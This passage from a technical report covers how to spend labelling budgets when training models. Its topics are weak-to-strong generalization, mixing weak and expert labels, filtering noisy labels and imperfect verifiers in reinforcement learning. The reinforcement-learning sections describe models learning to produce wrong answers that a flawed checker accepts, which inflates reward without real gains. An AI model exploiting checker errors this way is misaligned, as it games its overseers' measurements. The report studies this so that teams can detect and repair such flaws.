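Systematic errors can raise the break-even price multiple without limit. Suppose quick reviews also miss every race condition, which again puts a 4% floor on the model's error rate, while thorough reviews catch them all. If the error above that floor shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, reaching a total error of 10% takes (10/6)² ≈ 2.8 times as many quick reviews as it would without the floor, so the multiple rises from 5 to 14. It is about 127 for a target of 5%, and no number of quick reviews is enough for a target of 4% or less.

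A model's existing knowledge can reduce the advantage of expert labels. A language model's pretraining data includes many descriptions of race conditions, so "secure" may be an easier pattern for it to fit than "secure, or insecure only because of a race condition". In that case, the model mainly learns from the flawed reviews which question people want answered, and the 4% floor may disappear.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

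A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can become more accurate than that supervisor, which researchers call *weak-to-strong generalization*. This is unsurprising when the supervisor's errors are random, because a model that averages over enough labels from a 70% accurate supervisor can be far more than 70% accurate. It is more interesting when the errors are systematic.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied that case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were interested in future models whose work, such as a million lines of code, is too complicated for people to judge. No such model existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

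They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned the large model on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling it could reach with ideal supervision. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

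If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copies all of its supervisor's mistakes has a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. On predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people prefer, a standard step in training assistants, students usually recovered only about 10%.

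Burns and colleagues improved the language results with a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Finding that point requires correct labels, so a few expert labels could be useful even if the model never trains on them. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did.

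Another experiment suggested that weak and correct labels can complement each other. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the large model's internal activations averaged 72% accuracy. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a classifier trained the same way reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two differences between their experiments and human supervision that could make their results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. The pretraining data also contained human discussion of tasks much like the test tasks, whereas a superhuman model may have knowledge that no person wrote down, which could be harder to draw out. None of their methods worked in every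 setting.

Later work confirmed that last point. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested the confidence loss with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student. The PGR was 61% on science questions but −11% on yes-or-no reading questions, where the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. It also warns against training too long on weak labels.

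### How the best mixture changes with the budget

Burns and colleagues compared students trained only on weak labels with students trained only on correct ones. A team can also buy some of each, and Mallen and Belrose measured which mixture works best. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples per task and used its predictions as weak labels. The strong model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on accurate labels for different examples. An accurate label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10. These prices were in an imaginary currency because the study had in mind tasks where real expert labels cost far more. Labels used to decide when to stop training also counted towards the budget.

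The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three benchmarks of yes-or-no questions where guessing scores 50%. The expert share of spending is calculated from the share of labels. For comparison, the last column gives the best accuracy when weak labels cost $0.50.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Best accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of labels | Expert share of spending | Best accuracy with $0.50 weak labels |
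|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% | about 53% | 63% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% | about 96% | 80% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% | 100% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose divide the results into three regimes. In the *quantity-dominant* regime, the team can afford very few accurate labels and too few weak ones for their benefit to level off, so it should spend the whole budget on weak labels. In the *mixed* regime, it can afford enough weak labels for their benefit to level off but not enough accurate ones to train on those alone, so it should buy both. In the *quality-dominant* regime, it can afford enough accurate labels that weak ones add nothing.

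Weak labels make up a smaller share of the spending than of the label count. With a $257 budget, nine labels in ten are weak, but roughly half the money goes to about 135 accurate labels. (The published shares are rounded, so the true fraction of the budget could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.) With a $1,025 budget, 30% of labels are weak, but they account for only about 4% of the spending.

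If the errors in weak labels were purely random, each dollar of weak labels would add a fixed amount to the effective sample size, as would each dollar of accurate labels, so the whole budget should go to whichever kind added more. A mixture is best when weak labels stop improving the model before it has reached its potential, as one would expect if their errors are partly systematic.

The last column shows how much weak labels help. When they cost $0.50 instead of $0.10, the best accuracy at $257 falls from 77% to 63%. Buying only accurate labels was one of the options, so 257 accurate labels alone gave at most 63%. At $1,025, accurate labels alone gave 80%, two points less than the mixture, a difference within the variation between runs.

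There is therefore no single break-even price. With a budget of $65, accurate labels weren't worth buying at ten times the price of weak ones. Mallen and Belrose also tried weak labels at $0.01. With a budget of $4,097, the best plan for the version of their method that used the confidence loss still contained no weak labels, so an accurate label was worth more than a hundred weak ones.

When a Qwen model eight times larger supplied more accurate weak labels, the mixed regime became less pronounced because weak labels achieved more on their own. Making the strong model larger had the opposite effect. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 accurate labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples, so Mallen and Belrose couldn't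 find a budget small enough to make weak labels worthwhile for that model. Size may not be the only reason it needed so few labels, since OpenAI had already trained it further and may use a better fine-tuning method.

These results give some support to Shlegeris's suggestion that teams training larger models should buy fewer, better labels. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the budget at which accurate labels become the better choice may now be much smaller for tasks already within a model's abilities.

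Putting two labelled examples in the prompt during fine-tuning also raised accuracy, by up to five points when weak labels cost $0.10. An expert label in the prompt helped about as much as a weak one, although label accuracy mattered a great deal for the fine-tuning data. With $0.50 weak labels and a budget of $257, adding the prompt examples raised the best accuracy from 63% to 73%, and the best plan then used only accurate labels. That result varied by ten points between runs, but it suggests that drawing on a model's existing capabilities can partly replace a large set of weak labels. Prompting without fine-tuning stayed at 58% at every budget. Having experts label the examples the model was least confident about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257.

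The dollar thresholds in the table shouldn't be applied to other projects. All the tasks had yes-or-no answers and resembled text the models had probably seen in pretraining, and the weak labeller was a small model, whose mistakes may differ from those of a hurried programmer. The benchmarks also weren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, which a security reviewer would need. Mallen and Belrose say that accurate labels might matter more at that level because they clarify edge cases, or less if the model already represents the task clearly. The budgets also leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak labeller. That makes sense if the weak labeller stands in for a non-expert person, but a team that builds its own this way has to pay for those labels.

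### Filtering weak labels

A team can also improve its weak labels by discarding those most likely to be wrong. If errors are random, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% makes each label worth 0.64 clean labels instead of 0.16, or four times as much. A filter that achieves this can discard up to three quarters of the labels without reducing their total value. This calculation ignores the possibility that the remaining examples may be unusually easy.

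Lang and colleagues use weak labels only where the strong model seems to need them. They take science exam questions with known answers, record which ones the strong model gets right, and train it to predict the probability that it can answer a new question. When that probability is above 80%, they replace the weak label with the model's own answer. For other questions, they keep the weak label but give 10% of the weight to the labels of similar questions.

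The table shows their test accuracy with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion.

| Task | Weak supervisor | Student, all weak labels | Student, selective method | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Commonsense reading questions | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

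The PGR rises from 45% to 71% on the first task, from 18% to 41% on the second and from 21% to 45% on the third. But the method beats the best competing method by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point. On the commonsense questions, most of the gain came from replacing weak labels with the strong model's own answers, and blending in the labels of similar questions added less.

Success then depends on whether a classifier can predict which questions the model will get right on a new task. Lang and colleagues measured how often their classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, where guessing would give 50%. After training on science exam questions, it scored 89% on other science questions and 80% on commonsense questions, but only 48% on school mathematics. Training it on mathematics raised that to just 69%. A team whose experts have labelled easy cases can't assume that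 such a classifier will work on hard ones.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) look for signs of error inside the weak model instead. Their trust function is a small neural network that estimates the probability that an answer is correct from the weak model's internal activations at the end of the answer. They train it on a dataset with correct labels, apply it to weak labels on new examples, and keep the labels with the highest scores. For general knowledge, they trained it on MMLU and used it on five other multiple-choice datasets, where 98% of the labels they kept were correct.

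The next table gives some of their results. Within each row, the three trained students saw the same number of examples.

| Task | Weak model and student | Weak model | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
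| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

On general knowledge, trusted weak labels did about as well as correct ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report how much of the improvement from correct labels each method recovers, measured from the untrained student's performance. This is stricter than PGR, which measures from the weak model's performance. In the first row, the student would have a PGR of 78% before any training because it already answered most questions correctly.

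The choice of puzzles explains most of the apparent advantage of weak labels over correct ones in the first chess result. The student scored 43.6% when trained on the correct moves for the puzzles that the trust function had selected, compared with 39.9% for correct moves on randomly chosen puzzles. Expert labels on the selected puzzles would therefore have worked almost as well as the weak model's labels. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, but a random sample with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain.

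Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of models on chess, using each student as the weak model for the next larger one. The final 14B student reached 48.2%. Each new trust function needs labelled examples, which are abundant for chess puzzles but not for most expert tasks.

Trust functions worked on new datasets with the same format but got worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. The team also has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small set of correct labels from the target task to set a cut-off, so that probably no more than 10% of the kept labels are wrong. In their example, only 16% of the weak labels passed. By the bound they use, if 5% of the kept labels are wrong, it takes about 600 expert checks to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

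*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) filters AI labels by agreement and uses no expert labels for individual steps. It trains a model to judge each step in an AI's reasoning about how switching off a gene affects a cell. Several AI labellers mark every step, and the method records whether they agree on it and whether they agree on similar steps. Training on 100,000 pieces of reasoning, chosen to balance clear and disputed steps, gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for all 351,000. In another experiment, training only on steps with both kinds of agreement used 62% of the step labels and scored nearly as well as using them all.

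This saves computing power but not labelling costs, since every labeller has to mark a step before anyone can see whether they agree. Checking for agreement also can't catch mistakes that all the labellers share. When a different model produced the reasoning, the selected sets scored 68.4% to 69.7%, below the full set's 70.6%. The labellers had also seen the correct final answer to each question, so the method still needs some ground truth.

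### Choosing among weak supervisors

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the most accurate of several weak supervisors can be a bad choice, because a student doesn't inherit all of its supervisor's errors.

Suppose one AI reviewer is too harsh on long files, and another makes larger errors that depend on something the student has no information about. A student that sees file length will learn the first reviewer's bias but can't reproduce the second reviewer's errors, which average out. The second reviewer is less accurate but may be the better teacher. In the simplest case that Li and Cai analyse, the student is a linear model and the measure is squared error, so that

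student's error = its error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

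Unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor is better, however much of it there is. Li and Cai construct two worlds that no method can distinguish without correct labels, because each supervisor gives the same labels in both and each student makes the same predictions. Only the correct answers differ. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels is less accurate than that supervisor, and in the other it is more accurate. The best mixture gives the first supervisor 5/8 of the weight in one world and 3/8 in the other.

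A fairly small number of expert labels can be enough to choose a good mixture of supervisors. With m supervisors and answers coded as +1 and −1, the expected extra squared error from choosing an imperfect mixture is at most (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of expert labels. With five supervisors and 400 expert labels, this bound is 0.01. For a given number of expert labels, the bound depends on the number of supervisors and not on how complicated the task is, whereas training a student from expert labels alone takes more labels as the task gets more complicated.

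This is a theoretical counterpart to the regimes that Mallen and Belrose observed. When expert labels are scarce, using them to choose between weak supervisors works better than training the student on them directly. Once they are plentiful, direct training works better, because even the best mixture of weak supervisors leaves some error. Suppose that remaining squared error is 0.05, the task has about 100 effective dimensions (roughly, independent things to learn), the label noise has a variance of 1 and there are five supervisors. By Li and Cai's approximation, weak supervision then loses its advantage at around (100 − 4)/0.05 ≈ 1,900 expert labels.

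All the experiments are synthetic, and the proofs don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, but the practical lesson still seems sound. A team should train a small student on each supervisor's labels and compare the students, not the supervisors, on a few hundred expert labels.

### An error that more weak labels can't remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain assumptions, common ways of using weak labels leave an error that more data cannot remove. They assume that a strong model can answer in several ways, which they call concepts, and that before alignment it uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak model uses them in the right proportions but carries them out badly. For example, the strong model may write excellent answers in the wrong tone, while the weak model uses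 the right tone but gets facts wrong.

Training the strong model directly on the weak answers teaches it their correct tone but also their factual errors. In refinement, the strong model instead reads weak answers as examples and writes improved versions, which become the training labels. This keeps the facts right, but some of the wrong tone remains because the weak answers rarely rule it out completely. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their framework, both methods stay biased even with unlimited data.

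Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge on the right answer. It separates the strong model's answers by concept, finds the concepts that match the weak answers, and combines the strong model's quality with the weak model's proportions. It works only if the concepts are different enough to tell apart, and they say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small experiment, they used answers from four weak models to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. Direct training reduced its accuracy, and refinement only partly transferred the persona. A simple version of their procedure transferred it with no loss of accuracy.

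The positive results from filtering mostly don't refute this objection, because Lang et al. and Uzunoğlu et al. both train their filters on correct labels from related tasks, which the theory assumes are unavailable. The selective method, which resembles refinement because the strong model supplies some of its own labels, still scored 2.8 to 6.5 points below a student trained on correct labels. Trust functions came closer. On general knowledge, they were statistically indistinguishable from correct labels in five of eight comparisons and better in one, but tests of that size can't rule out a small permanent error. In the last row of the chess results, the student was still 13 points behind.

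The successful experiments also used questions with a known right answer, so a filter could learn to recognise correct labels. The theory deals with uncertainty about which kind of answer people want, and a filter for correctness may not help with that. The coding team could probably train a filter on public examples of known security holes. But if the company has its own rules about which services may read customer data, public examples won't cover them, and the programmers will have to label some relevant changes themselves.

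## How much do wrong labels harm reinforcement learning?

In the experiments so far, models learned by copying labels. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, and the labels determine which of them earn a reward.

### From reference answer to reward

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. It works best in fields where a computer can test answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16. The checker tests each one against a reference, such as a known solution or a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

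A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), decides how strongly to push each answer up or down with

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the checker accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get +1.29. The model learns less from the two right answers and also learns to repeat a wrong one. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves.

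RLVR needs human labels even though nobody grades the individual answers. People write the reference answers and the tests, and they decide what counts as a match, for example whether the checker should treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Training reuses each decision many times. With 16 answers per problem and three passes through the data, one reference answer determines 48 rewards.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that mistakes are common at every stage. Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, and these had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Tests for computer programs tend to accept wrong programs, because they can't cover every case. Reference answers can also be wrong, as were 11% of the solutions in HumanEval,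 a widely used programming benchmark.

### How much signal is left

Let p be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and q the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns p. The gap between them is

J = 1 − p − q

With a perfect checker the gap is 1, so errors multiply the learning signal by J. (If p and q both equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor that applies to randomly flipped labels.) In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based mathematics checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.50.

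Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how J affects training when errors are random. The model improves if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. At a J of 0.5, it needs about twice as many training steps. This result assumes that chance fluctuations average out and that training doesn't penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Many training methods do apply such a penalty, and a lower J then also lowers the final accuracy.

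For example, if a set of tests accepts 20% of faulty programs and rejects 10% of sound ones, J is 0.7, so the model should make very roughly 70% of the progress it would make with perfect tests in the same training time. Rad and colleagues tried this case and several others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and added random errors to the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems at the first attempt. The table shows the results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

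| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change (points) | Share of the gain with perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 | – |

The result at 0.7 is close to the prediction. At 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, probably in part because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Most answers are wrong early in training, so a high false-positive rate rewards many wrong answers. This widens the spread of scores and shrinks every advantage.

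The last row fits less well, because a J of −0.1 should have caused a slow decline, but the model lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers. Their software gave zero to any answer over the length limit, so longer answers would have added false negatives and lowered J further. Two passes through the data are too few to show whether a model with a noisy checker would eventually catch up.

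### Do wrong labels matter at all?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that correct labels hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on the MATH-500 problem set. Training with correct reference answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, with wrong reference answers by 24.1, and with random rewards by 21.4. To get plausible wrong answers, they took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept those that the answer key marked as wrong.

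Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, picked questions at random and reversed the rewards for every answer to them. With 40% of questions reversed, J was only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Training failed when 50% were reversed. They also rewarded typical reasoning phrases without checking the answers, and accuracy briefly reached 70%. They concluded that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. The low starting score supports this conclusion. Shao and colleagues measured about 42% for the same model before training, so much of the improvement from 5% may have come from learning to answer in the required form.

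Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong reference answers used by Shao and colleagues and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker hadn't recognised the right answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer and GPT-5 to judge whether answers matched. They then removed 16.4% of the references, leaving 12,769 problems. They checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and found no remaining errors.

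They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. Compared with correct labels, entirely wrong labels lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, and by 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two sets of competition problems. The model trained on entirely wrong labels did no better than one rewarded for any answer in the required format. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. When the models could make several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the model had before this training.

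Changing the algorithm didn't make up for the wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO on data with 50% wrong labels. One was designed to correct for label noise, and they gave it the true error rate. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels.

Their last experiment is the most relevant to an oversight budget because it used real mistakes by human annotators. Zhu and Kang took 600 random examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning English questions into database queries. One member of their team proposed each correction and another person checked it. They found errors in 372 examples, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and the corrected examples, and tested them on questions that other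 people had already corrected. Training on the corrected examples improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Models trained on the original examples with the noise-correcting algorithm scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples.

### Random errors and errors the model can learn

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by separating kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning down, because they average out over many steps.

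A wrong reference answer gives the same misleading rewards every time the problem comes up, so its errors don't average out in this way. The checker rejects every right answer to that problem, so q is 1 and J is −p, where p is now the share of wrong answers that match the wrong reference. J is close to zero if the model would almost never give that answer, and the problem is then wasted. But if the reference is a mistake the model often makes, J is clearly negative and training reinforces the mistake. Zhu and Kang's wrong references came from the model's own errors, so they were easy for it to match. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct references, and its answers became less varied.

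Checkers can do more damage when they wrongly accept a class of answers that the model can learn to produce. Suppose a checker catches every fault except one, and 2% of the model's wrong answers have that fault. A team that measured the checker before training would find p = 0.02 and J = 0.98. But answers with the fault earn the full reward, and they may be easier to produce than right ones. If training raises their share of the wrong answers to 90%, J falls to 0.1, even though the checker is the same.

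Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of wrong labels by adding chosen errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Always rejecting a certain kind of right answer had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that kind. When the checker always accepted certain wrong answers, the model sometimes stopped improving early and sometimes collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with one pattern of false positives and 0.6% with another. In one run that stalled, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, so almost every answer earned a reward and the model had little left to learn from.

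The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that one pattern of errors made the model collapse, while a broader version of that pattern, with a higher error rate, only made it level off.

Systematic false positives are not always disastrous. In another study in the survey, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and the problem didn't grow over 800 steps. A model can exploit a checker's error only if it sometimes produces the wrong answers the checker accepts, so a checker that was safe for a weak model may be unsafe for a stronger one.

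### Results that don't fit

Some results contradict the rule that random errors only slow learning. When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with 30% of questions reversed. J was 0.4, so the model should still have improved, only more slowly. They attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning ability but didn't test that explanation separately. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study with a fixed amount of training, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

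The harm may also depend on whether errors affect one answer or the whole group. Lv and colleagues expected errors on single answers to have little effect on final accuracy, so they reversed the labels for whole questions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found signs of the opposite when they trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. Reversing the results for whole groups lowered performance by less than 1 point at rates up to 20% and by about 2 points at 30%. The drop was large at rates of 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

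When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the labels of 10% of single answers, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. Reversing a whole group's labels exactly reverses every advantage, so on average the signal only shrinks. Reversing a single label also distorts the average and standard deviation for the rest of the group. But they ran the single-answer experiment only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

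When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This was also surprising, because the model should rarely match a random number, so most problems should have been harmless. One possible reason is that GRPO gives a single accepted answer among 16 an advantage of +3.87, so occasional matches can cause large changes.

The 21.4-point gain from random rewards also needs a separate explanation, since random rewards don't use reference answers. In a revised version of their work, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the model. They argue that clipping can strengthen the model's existing habits even if rewards are random, and warn that the gain may not reflect better reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped training on random rewards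 mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests a problem with the test itself, which the model may have seen in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Most models outside the Qwen family also improved little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards.

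Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. This narrow range affects how much weight the whole literature deserves. Before relying on a claim that its model can tolerate 20% or 40% wrong labels, a team should test the claim on that model, using problems the model can't have memorised.

### Correct the old problems or add new ones?

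A team can often make up for random errors with more computing power instead of expert time. Rad and colleagues approximate training time as 1/J times what it would be with a perfect checker, so raising J from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts that multiple from 1.43 to 1.11. Erdil and colleagues projected $480 of compute per task for large models. At that price, the higher J saves about $150 per task, enough to pay for two and a half hours of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. If compute costs only $10 per task, it saves about $3, or three minutes of the programmer's time.

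Extra computing power doesn't fix wrong reference answers, so the team has to choose between correcting the problems it has and buying more. Let w be the share of references that are wrong, and suppose each wrong one cancels the benefit of h right ones. Checking an existing problem, and correcting it if necessary, gains w(1 + h) useful problems on average. A new problem from the same source gains 1 − w(1 + h), because it may be wrong too. Checking is the better buy when

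cost of a check / cost of a new problem < w(1 + h) / (1 − w(1 + h))

The table shows the highest price at which a check is still worth buying, as a multiple of the price of a new problem.

| Wrong references | If wrong ones are merely useless (h = 0) | If each cancels one right one (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 62% | 1.6 | any price |

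When 62% of examples are wrong, as in the database examples, checking is the better use of the budget even if it costs one and a half times as much as a new problem. If each wrong example also cancels out a right one, adding examples from that source does more harm than good. At a 5% error rate, checking is worthwhile only if it is very cheap, so the team should usually add problems instead. The calculation assumes that checkers find and correct every error and that new problems are no more varied than the old ones. Zhu and Kang didn't test it directly, because they kept the number of examples at about 600 and never compared correcting examples with buying more uncorrected ones.

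Repairing a checker can take less work than correcting references, since one repair may fix the rewards for many problems. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. Errors can also be concentrated in a few places. Another study sampled 16 answers per programming task to predict which tests would accept wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected false positives.

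More accurate checkers don't always produce much better models, though. One checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Lv and colleagues found a similar pattern on open-ended questions, where a model trained on human preferences gave the rewards. When they compared the trained assistants' answers in pairs, the assistant trained with an 85% accurate reward model won only 4 percentage points more often than it lost against one trained with a 75% accurate reward model, but 25 points more often against one trained with a 65% accurate reward model. The level at which accuracy stops mattering varies between tasks. In another study in the survey, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the model worse, and only judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

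Teams should first repair the false positives that the model can learn to produce, however rare they are at the start. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker once every 10 steps instead of making this repair was enough to keep a model from levelling off early, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. A team whose only perfect checker is an expert could hardly afford checks that often.

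The coding team should therefore save some of its review hours for the training period. Every few hundred steps, the programmers can review a random sample of the changes that pass the tests to see whether the share of faulty ones is rising. If that share and the average reward are both rising, the team should stop training and repair the tests before paying for more coding problems.

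## Does choosing which examples to label beat choosing at random?

The programmers could let an algorithm choose which changes they label next, which researchers call *active learning*. Usually, a model trains on a few labels and scores a large pool of unlabelled examples, people label the ones that look most useful, and the cycle repeats.

### Finding a cut-off with ten labels

Active learning works best in a simple search. Suppose a tool gives every code change a risk score between 0 and 1. Changes above some unknown cut-off are insecure, those below it are secure, and a team wants to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. The team first reviews a change that scores 0.5. If that change is insecure, the cut-off must be lower, so the team next reviews a change that scores 0.25. Each review halves the interval that could contain the cut-off, so after ten reviews it is 1/1,024 wide.

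Random reviews only show that the cut-off lies somewhere between the highest-scoring change found secure and the lowest-scoring one found insecure. If scores are evenly spread, the midpoint of that gap is off by about 1/(2n) on average after n reviews. Getting the average error down to 0.001 takes 500 random reviews, and a 95% chance of an error that small takes about 1,500. In general, an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) chosen labels but on the order of 1/ε random ones.

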